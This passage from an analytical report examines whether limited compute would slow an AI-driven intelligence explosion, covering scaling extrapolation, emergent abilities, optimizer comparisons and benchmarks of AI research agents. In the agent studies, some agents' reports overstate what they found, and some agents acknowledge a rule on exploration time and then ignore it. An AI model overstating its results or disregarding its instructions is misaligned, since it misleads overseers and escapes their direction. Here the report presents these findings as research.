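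The extrapolation alone did not give a clear answer. The curves suggested that placing the layers after each step would eventually do better if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that placing them before would stay ahead if both designs shared one. Lourie and colleagues found that estimates of the irreducible loss vary greatly from one sample of small runs to another, so they relied more on the results near their data and on how hard each design was to tune. They also knew the accepted answer in advance, which makes this weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new design. They recommend their approach only for changes to the model, because models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities.

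Small tests are less well established for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage in its o3 model as in o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe progress with an S-shaped curve:

success rate = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

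R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the highest rate the method can reach, and C_mid is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain. The exponent k sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) and closely predicted the success rate at 100,000. This is only a twofold extrapolation, and it predicts the rest of a run from its beginning, so it is more useful for stopping weak candidates early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also have this use in mind in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*.

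Khatri and colleagues chose between methods using tests of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of their largest run. They repeated one test three times and found that the estimated maximum success rate varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Some choices, such as small batches, looked better early in training but were worse later, and the fitted curves could show this before the test ended.

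The effect of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the maximum success rate from 0.52 to 0.61 with the original method, but made little difference once the other improvements were in place. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, at least four times as much as its largest run, so learning which small tests to trust can itself take a lot of compute.

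### Experiments that get cheaper

Davidson argues in his note for Forethought that the bottleneck objection holds the wrong input fixed. In his view, research depends on the number of experiments, which would grow along with cognitive labour in an intelligence explosion because better algorithms let each experiment use less compute.

The saving could be large. Amodei thought the cost of a given capability was already falling fourfold a year. If the compute needed fell at the same rate, a test that now takes a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run would take a four-thousandth a year later.

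The argument works only if the capability of the tested models stays fixed. Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient, while frontier runs use as much compute as before. A laboratory that could run 333 tests can now run 3,333 tests of equally capable models. But the frontier model is now as capable as one trained with ten times the compute under the old algorithms. Measured in old-algorithm compute, the gap between the small tests and the frontier has grown from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and an error of 0.01 in the exponent shifts the predicted reducible loss by 10 percent instead of 7.

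If the laboratory instead makes its test models more capable to keep the distance at 1,000-fold, the number of tests falls back to 333. Davidson's argument therefore depends on whether researchers can extrapolate further and further as software improves. During the 100,000-fold efficiency gain he uses to define an intelligence explosion, the distance would grow from 1,000-fold to 100-million-fold, and the same error in the exponent would shift the prediction by 20 percent. The laboratory could limit this error by occasionally training a large model to check its forecasts, but each check would use compute that could have run many small tests.

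Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed as it should have if those experiments were a bottleneck.

This is good evidence that progress does not rise and fall with the number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about a laboratory with a million automated researchers, because during those ten years a shortage of researchers may have limited progress more than the number of such experiments did. That number could become the limit once researchers are plentiful.

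How much Davidson's point helps also depends on what researchers want to know. Lourie and colleagues could use models of 134 million parameters to study where to place normalization layers, and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for such a study every year. Research on an ability that appears only in the most capable models would still need large runs until algorithms became efficient enough for a small run to produce that ability.

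## Effects that appear only at large scale

A laboratory that relies on small tests could overlook an ability, adopt the wrong method, or start a large run that fails in a way no small run did. To avoid these mistakes, researchers must either run experiments at close to frontier scale or find a test that predicts large-scale effects with little compute.

### Abilities absent from small models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small language models seemed to lack. It defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² calculations. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²²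 calculations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

Abilities that appear only at large scale can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design of about the same size. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that change, after training with about eight times as much compute.

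In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose the chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises from 30 to 60 to 90 percent as models grow. The chance of getting all five right then goes from 0.2 to 8 to 59 percent, which looks like a sudden leap. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues redrew the curves with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, though they allowed that some jumps might be real. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six of their tasks improved while accuracy was still near chance. They doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick a category.

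Later work supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Even this continuous measure began to improve only after the model's loss had fallen below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes some jumps to chance. It trained small models on addition from different random starting points, and at many sizes most models either learned to handle longer numbers or failed. A researcher who trains one model of each size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth curve by chance.

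The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps at large scale but not all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

The cause of the jump affects whether a laboratory short of compute needs a large run. If the scoring caused it, a better measure removes that need. If luck caused it, repeating small runs may be enough. If the ability really appears only below a certain loss, the laboratory needs a model that reaches that loss, although better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train one.

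Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that models start to succeed at a task at a smaller scale if they are fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task after their initial training. They measured how this starting point changes with the amount of fine-tuning data, and used this to predict the scale at which models would succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases, the predictions were accurate for models trained with up to four times as much compute. This is much less than the 333-fold extrapolation of loss in the Delphi project.

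### Methods whose advantage changes with size

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW, long the standard choice, adjusts each parameter separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon adjust whole matrices of parameters together. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. For models with 0.1 billion parameters, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as the best alternatives to reach the same loss, but for models with 1.2 billion it needed only 1.1 times as much. A laboratory that tested only the smallest models would have expected switching to save up to 29 percent of its training compute, rather than the 9 percent it would have saved on the larger ones. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

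Some of the larger speed-ups claimed earlier arose because several papers compared their new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW, a problem unrelated to scale. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW about twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

Poor settings may also explain why the advantage shrank. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the μP rule to Muon and two similar optimizers. All three kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with the adapted rules, but quickly lost it with the wrong ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the original comparison, changed the optimizer itself by fixing the overall size of each weight matrix and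 of each update. The modified Muon was 20 to 30 percent faster than the baselines at 1.2 billion parameters. It also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion, though the team chose the settings for that comparison by hand.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) later used Muon to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active at a time, on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss and better benchmark results than AdamW while processing twice as much data at each step. The predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters therefore does not seem to apply to Muon in general.

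Later papers found other reversals. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW overtakes Muon after fine-tuning if the model was pretrained on enough data. Larger models reach this point with less data per parameter. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that, for models that generate images or video, Muon achieved a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps at every size from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But Muon's steps take longer, so AdamW reached some intermediate losses in less time.

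The optimizer research shows that cognitive labour can fix some failures of small tests with little compute, since researchers developed the better scaling rules on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. But they knew what to fix because someone had already trained models large enough for the problem to appear.

### Gains that grow with compute

Other methods become more valuable as models grow, so small tests understate their value. Suppose loss falls with compute with a scaling exponent of 0.10 for a new method and 0.08 for the old one, and both have the same irreducible loss. Each tenfold increase in the new method's compute multiplies its compute advantage by 10^(0.10/0.08 − 1), or about 1.8. A method that needs 32 times less compute than the old one at full scale would show no advantage in a test with a millionth of the compute.

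Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give evidence that the largest past gains depended on scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early form of the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain. But the improvements made to the Transformer after 2017 gave about the same gain at every size tested.

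The second large gain came from correcting a failed extrapolation. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws and concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how gradually to raise the learning rate at the start of training. The two rules gave similar results within the range Kaplan tested but diverged for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, assuming developers had followed the earlier rule.

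Together, these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. Other researchers had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold improvement for 2012 to 2023. The exact numbers in the reconstruction are uncertain because its experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result considerably.

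Those models were small, but they still revealed that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a ladder of small runs can sometimes identify a method with this property. A method that makes small models worse and large ones better would be harder to identify, because researchers would probably discard it unless it clearly improved faster with compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show what an extreme dependence on scale would mean for an intelligence explosion. The usual model multiplies algorithmic quality, A, by training compute, T, to get a model's capability, C. They compare it with

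C = min(A, T) · T

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 increases capability from 20 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms but have too little compute to benefit from them.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply with an argument from directed technical change. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that suit the scale available to them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past dependence on scale would then be a poor guide to research on fixed compute, though no one knows how many such methods exist.

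### Faults in large training runs

Some large training runs become unstable, with the loss suddenly rising instead of falling, even though the same settings worked in smaller models. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced two known instabilities, in which certain internal values grow out of control, by training small models with unusually high learning rates. Remedies already used in large models worked equally well in the small ones. In two cases, the researchers could predict an instability before it occurred by tracking how internal signals changed with model size.

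Researchers can use these small proxies to study a known fault and test remedies with much less compute. The proxies are less helpful for a fault that no one has seen, because researchers have to know which conditions to exaggerate.

Research on problems with connecting many chips requires a lot of hardware, but not necessarily much computation. In Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations, a quarter used a negligible number of calculations. One of them, ZeRO, divides the memory needed for training among many chips. Developing it required hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s, but only briefly. A laboratory with a large cluster could run many such tests between longer experiments.

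### Benchmarks that do not follow loss

Customers pay for useful abilities rather than low loss, and the link between the two is often weak. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent) as loss fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

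In a test of conversational question answering, the text used to measure loss also determined which of two training datasets seemed to produce better models at a given loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho caution that their results describe current practice, and that better measurement might make more tasks predictable.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that such models have similar abilities at the same loss, even if their designs differ. Li and colleagues' result for Muon and AdamW suggests that this may not hold after fine-tuning. Comparing models this way also doesn't help with research on training data, which may be a large omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Small models can still guide choices about data, as Magnusson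 and colleagues found, but researchers can't make those choices from loss alone.

Benchmark scores are more predictable for the best models than for any one model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the highest scores that developers can usually reach with a given amount of training compute. They fitted the relationship to older models and checked it on newer ones. For four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the predicted limit was within two percentage points of the intended share. In mathematics, however, newer models kept exceeding the limit. These forecasts describe what developers achieve as a group, so they help little in choosing between two untested methods.

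### Training that needs a capable model

Some methods work only on models that are already fairly good. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only for models trained with more than about 10²³ calculations. In one study, training models to follow written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but improved much larger ones. A laboratory that tested either method only on small models would have rejected it.

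This problem is severe in reinforcement learning on long tasks, because the model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce what it did. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model has the same chance of completing each one.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the task | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | about 1,250 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 |

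A small model that completes 70 percent of the steps would produce almost no successes to learn from, so an experiment on it would provide little evidence of how well the method works on a stronger model. There is little published evidence on this, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that most scaling laws for reinforcement learning are unpublished.

One remedy is to reward the model for completing parts of the task. If it earns a reward after every five steps and has a 70 percent chance of completing each step, it has a 17 percent chance of earning the first reward. But this tests how well the method teaches short tasks, and the method may work differently on long ones. Researchers can also start many experiments from the same capable model, so they do its original training only once. They still need enough compute to run many long attempts with that model.

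The model size needed for a method to work can fall. Soon after the study in which instruction training harmed small models, other researchers got it to work on smaller models of a different design. Automated researchers could look for more such designs, but their experiments would need the larger model until they found one.

### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

These failures are the best reason to think that near-frontier experiments are essential, and that having a fixed number of them would hold research back. Whitfill and Wu's estimated elasticity of −0.10 suggests that researchers cannot easily replace them. But Davidson points out, in his note for Forethought, that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen for ten years without slowing algorithmic progress.

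But the other inputs changed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They use recent growth rates of about threefold a year for both research staff and the compute used in experiments. After five years at these rates, laboratories could run between a quarter and a thirteenth as many near-frontier experiments as before, but would have 243 times as many researchers.

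The CES formula gives the effect on the pace of research. The table assumes ρ = −0.4, the value for manufacturing, and equal initial weights. It treats near-frontier experiments as the input that complements labour.

| Yearly growth of frontier runs | Near-frontier experiments after five years | Pace of research after five years | Further speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| fourfold | ÷ 4.2 | 1.15 | 16% |
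| fivefold | ÷ 12.9 | 0.40 | 10% |

In the first row, the pace of research hardly changes even though near-frontier experiments become much scarcer, because growth in staff makes up for the loss. Adding more researchers after that would achieve very little. Research can therefore go a decade without slowing down and still face a severe bottleneck once researchers become abundant. The calculation probably overstates the severity of the bottleneck, because it ignores duplicated work and counts new employees as equal to earlier ones.

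Davidson points out that ideas get harder to find, so constant research effort should produce slower and slower progress. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, algorithms improve threefold a year while research effort also grows threefold. If effort had barely grown, as in the first row, progress should have slowed. Something other than near-frontier experiments and extra staff probably helped.

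Better extrapolation is one candidate. Over the decade, researchers developed scaling laws, corrected Kaplan's mistake and learned to carry settings from small models to large ones, so they learned more from each small test. Davidson expects automated researchers to make this kind of reorganization. But laboratories were also running many more small tests, since compute for experiments would grow 243-fold in five years at the same rate of threefold a year. That growth would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

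Barnett's data suggest that researchers seldom need near-frontier experiments to invent a method. About half the innovations in his catalogue would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Among those that needed a substantial amount, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, slowly enough that the experiments shrank relative to frontier runs by a factor of 10 to 30 every five years. His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method works at scale, where near-frontier experiments would matter most.

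It is also uncertain whether researchers kept inventing new algorithms at the same pace. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from using the Transformer with more and more compute. They illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers of the same design. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63 percent a year compared with the LSTM, but it does not grow at all compared with a standard Transformer. Invention could therefore have slowed while measured progress continued, which weakens Davidson's argument. If they are right, an intelligence explosion on fixed chips is also less likely, because it would lack this source of progress.

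Over the past decade, laboratories had to find methods for runs many times larger than any they had tried. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could avoid this problem if its frontier runs stayed the same size. It could test promising methods at that size and keep using the results, unless its models became so capable that the old tests no longer applied.

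## Choosing and designing experiments better

Even if experiments must stay the same size, a laboratory can save compute by running fewer of them. Researchers can think harder about which ideas to test and how to design the tests, and they can stop a run once it looks unpromising. Automated researchers would have far more time for this than people do, but current AI systems do some of it badly.

### Fewer trials for each discovery

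Most trials in machine learning yield no improvement. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI agent that the researcher Andrej Karpathy used to improve the training code of a small language model. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, or roughly one in 35. Together, those changes cut training time by about 11 percent.

A reviewer who screened the ideas first could lower this number without being very accurate. Suppose the reviewer rejects 80 percent of the useless ideas and 20 percent of the useful ones. The agent then runs 152 trials and finds 16 useful changes, or one for every 9.5 trials. Losing four good ideas matters little if generating new ones takes little compute. A perfect reviewer would leave one trial per useful change, so screening could reduce the trials needed per useful change by at most a factor of 35 here.

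Researchers learn most from a test when they are least sure how it will turn out. A test with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit of information, but if researchers are 95 percent sure of the outcome, it yields only 0.29 bits on average. Suppose a model gets worse after engineers make 16 changes at once, and one of them is the cause. Checking the changes one at a time could take 15 runs, while removing half of the remaining candidates in each run would find the cause in four.

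Varying several factors at once also helps. To test seven changes, a researcher might compare one ordinary run with seven runs that each include one change. A factorial design also uses eight runs, but includes each change in four of them, so every comparison is between four runs with the change and four without it. Matching that precision by changing one thing at a time would take 32 runs, four for each version. The design can mislead when the effect of one change depends on another. Khatri and colleagues, for example, found that using more precise numbers in a model's last layer helped only with their original recipe.

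Random variation between runs wastes compute because it leads researchers to drop good ideas. If a new method is better than the old one by one standard deviation of this variation, the old method will still look better 24 percent of the time when each is run once. Four runs of each lower the risk to 8 percent but use four times the compute. Giving both methods the same starting point and the same order of data achieves the same precision without extra runs if it removes three-quarters of the variance in the difference between their results.

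### Stopping weak runs early

A common way to save compute on weak candidates is successive halving. Researchers train every candidate briefly, drop the worst, give the survivors more compute and repeat. Despite the name, they can keep any fraction at each round. Suppose there are 81 candidates and fully testing each one takes 81 units of compute, or 6,561 units in total. The table shows the compute used if researchers keep the best third each round and triple the compute for each survivor.

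| Round | Candidates | Budget for each | Units used if every run restarts | Units used if survivors continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 | 54 |
| Total | | | 405 | 297 |

Restarting each time uses 405 units, a 16-fold saving. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a version in which survivors continue from where they stopped, which raises the saving to 22-fold. That version is harder to use when developers plan the learning rate around the full length of a run.

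The saving depends on early rankings resembling final ones, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out. The best candidate has to survive four cuts. With a 90 percent chance of surviving each, it wins 66 percent of the time, but with a 70 percent chance it wins only 24 percent of the time. *FlexHB* (2024) found that successive halving stopped many runs with good settings and let some with poor settings continue. One cause was that it ranked candidates only within their own batch, so the paper proposes also ranking them against candidates from earlier batches.

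Some methods start slowly but finish well, so researchers can rank runs by their predicted final performance. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes this approach as a more general form of successive halving. Work on forecasting can replace some compute, because a better forecast makes it safe to stop runs sooner.

The possible improvement is limited, though, because even someone who knew the winner in advance and ran it once to confirm would use 81 units, a fifth of 405. Successive halving dates from 2013 and needs almost no judgement, so AI companies probably already get much of this reduction. Better judgement could achieve more by improving the list of candidates.

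### AI systems against human experts

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured it on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. Using the same coding agent in every trial kept differences in programming skill from deciding the outcome. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total.

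Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of whom had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each problem under the same limits and with the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the AI system needed

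Both amounts are those needed to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the AI system reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. If a multiplier of 2.3 applied to all of a company's experiments, it would raise the manufacturing speed ceiling from 5.7 to about 13. A ceiling of 30 would require a multiplier of roughly five, which the leading models would reach in less than four more months at the recent rate of improvement.

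This extrapolation is doubtful, partly because the multiplier measures only how quickly a model matches an expert's result, so surpassing that result doesn't raise it. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores after the full 40 hours, the models' performance relative to the experts had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. An intelligence explosion would depend more on new results than on faster ways to get results that experts can already achieve. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human submissions, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention.

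The problems also had clear scores that took only minutes to compute. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from the model, because researchers often have to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Every attempt used a single chip, so a multiplier of 2 means getting a result in half the time, but not necessarily in the same time with half the chips.

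One of their trials directly tested whether extra thinking reduces the need for experiments. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had either written 200,000 tokens or received the result of the current run. The model began recording numerical predictions and listing conditions for stopping a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost rose by 53 percent.

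Reasoning also uses compute. An average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, of which 40 hours on the chip would account for about $100. The AI systems' reasoning therefore cost more than the experiments, at least at the prices AI companies charge their customers. Much of this expense may be avoidable, since a small software change in preliminary trials cut the cost of the system that designed the experiments to about a fifth.

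### Agents with open research questions

AI systems do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning and a separate allowance of chip time. The agents handled all the engineering and proposed hypotheses much like the original researchers' early ideas, but those researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

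Both agents ran experiments too small to settle the question. They tried promising ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, got weak results and moved on to something less ambitious. One had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their reasoning budgets unspent. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake on one of the questions. It spent nearly all its money trying hypotheses for two days and had little left to test the best one on a larger scale.

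Kirgis and colleagues argue that more compute would not have changed the outcome, because the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, not to the number of tests. They studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the team were also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the record of unspent money is hard to attribute to bias.

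In an earlier study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers and judged 49.6 percent of them underpowered. They then repeated the work in eight fields with one agent, Codex, replacing its A6000 chip with faster H100 hardware. The average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. This is good evidence that Codex could not make use of the extra computing power, but the test covered only one agent, running on GPT-5.4, and AI reviewers gave the scores. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the new hardware was one H100 or eight.

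Newer agents seem to make better use of a larger budget. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents improve a small AI system by changing its training data, settings and supporting software, and pay for each training run and evaluation. Doubling the budget from $500 to $1,000 improved the result in three of four cases. The agents had a benchmark score to aim for, which may be why extra compute helped them more than it would have helped the agents writing papers.

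*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that had a clear score but required invention. Agents had to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their reports overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. Because they had prior knowledge of the human method, their results are weaker evidence about the ability to invent one.

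### Predicting results without running the experiment

A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment may not need to run it. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight machine learning contests. They then gave five models the code and a description of each idea, and asked them to predict the score after the change.

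Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues show that, if predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, a model's top-ranked idea achieves, on average, a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, that fraction is 70 percent. More reasoning raised its R² from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest.

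In the bell-curve model, testing only the idea that such predictions rank highest out of 100 would bring about as much gain as testing 16 random ideas and keeping the best. With 10,000 ideas, the top pick would be worth about 170 random tests. A hundredfold increase in ideas, which cognitive labour can supply, would thus replace roughly ten times as many trials, and in the model the saving keeps growing as more ideas are added.

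Real ideas probably won't fit this calculation so well. The value of the top pick rises much more slowly than the number of trials it replaces, from 1.8 to 2.7 standard deviations above the average in this example. The calculation also assumes that predictions stay equally accurate for the most extreme ideas, but all five models underestimated large changes. Accuracy varied by task as well, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, which probably made it easier to predict whether a change would help than it is in ordinary research, where people expect every idea to help.

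Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict experiment scores, using 1,173 experiments from their own trials. They compared the models' errors with those of a simple rule that repeats the last score, and with the smallest error that random variation allows. The models have closed about half the gap between the two. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it by about October 2030. Prediction has improved much more gradually than the compute multiplier, so the recent jump in the multiplier probably has other causes, such as more reliable work over a long series of experiments.

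### Wasted compute or learned judgement

On one reading of this evidence, present agents waste so much compute that better judgement could bring large gains on the same chips. In *TasteVal*, for example, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied randomly between runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, tended to put several training runs into one experiment, and seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

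Better software around a model can correct some of this. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, built a system that sorts research ideas into groups, ranks them using past results, and divides a fixed number of trials between promising groups and little-explored ones. It matched the strongest rival system's best score up to 3.1 times faster. Its average final scores were only 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points higher on the two sets of problems, so the system again improved speed more than the quality of the result.

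Other bad habits were harder to fix. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, but the agents acknowledged the rule and later ignored it. AI reviewers found many of the same flaws in the papers as human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better tests. This might mean the models already have some of the necessary judgement but fail to act on it. However, neither agent wrote a good paper, so the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper.

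Judgement may itself come from experiments, which would weaken the reorganization argument. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained on the results of past machine learning runs predicted new results better than much larger general models, using at most one-thirteenth of the chip time. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. They found that giving a model more research knowledge could improve its ranking of ideas more than switching to another model or increasing its reasoning effort.

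Better judgement raises the speed ceiling, like any other way of getting more from each unit of compute. If a laboratory can improve its judgement by thinking alone, abundant cognitive labour keeps raising the ceiling, but if judgement depends on the number of past experiments, fixed compute limits how fast it can improve. A laboratory with a year's worth of results from its present chips would need another year to double its records, and two more years to double them again.

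Learning from past experiments can begin with little new compute. The records that Wang and colleagues used represent about 171,000 hours on H100 chips, or 6 percent of the chip-hours in DeepSeek-V3's final training run, though that run used H800s. Large AI companies presumably have far more records, including unpublished failures, and automated researchers could study all of them closely. This could greatly improve the researchers' judgement before the companies ran any new experiments.

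Records of old experiments are likely to become less useful as research moves on. Results from one training method may be a poor guide to a very different one, and even a large company has few records of near-frontier experiments. If automated researchers changed their methods quickly, their past results would also lose relevance quickly, and they would need to run new experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, likewise warns that compute could still hold back progress after agents overcome their current weaknesses in judgement and creativity.

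## Replacing physical experiments with simulation

Researchers still have to run some experiments, however well they choose them. Aircraft designers, weapons scientists and drug developers have had the same problem and moved part of their testing onto computers. Their experience gives some idea of how far simulation can replace costly experiments and how long the change takes.

### Wind tunnels and airliner wings

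To test a wing in a wind tunnel, engineers have to build a model of it, and even a slight change of shape means building another. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates how air flows around a shape, so engineers can test the change on a computer instead.

Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767 in 1980, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. The figures come from *Testimony of Michael Garrett* (Garrett, 2006), in which Boeing's director of airplane performance told the US Senate how the company used supercomputers. An earlier company statement, Boeing (2003), gave the 767's total as "more than 50", which would make the fall closer to fivefold than sevenfold.

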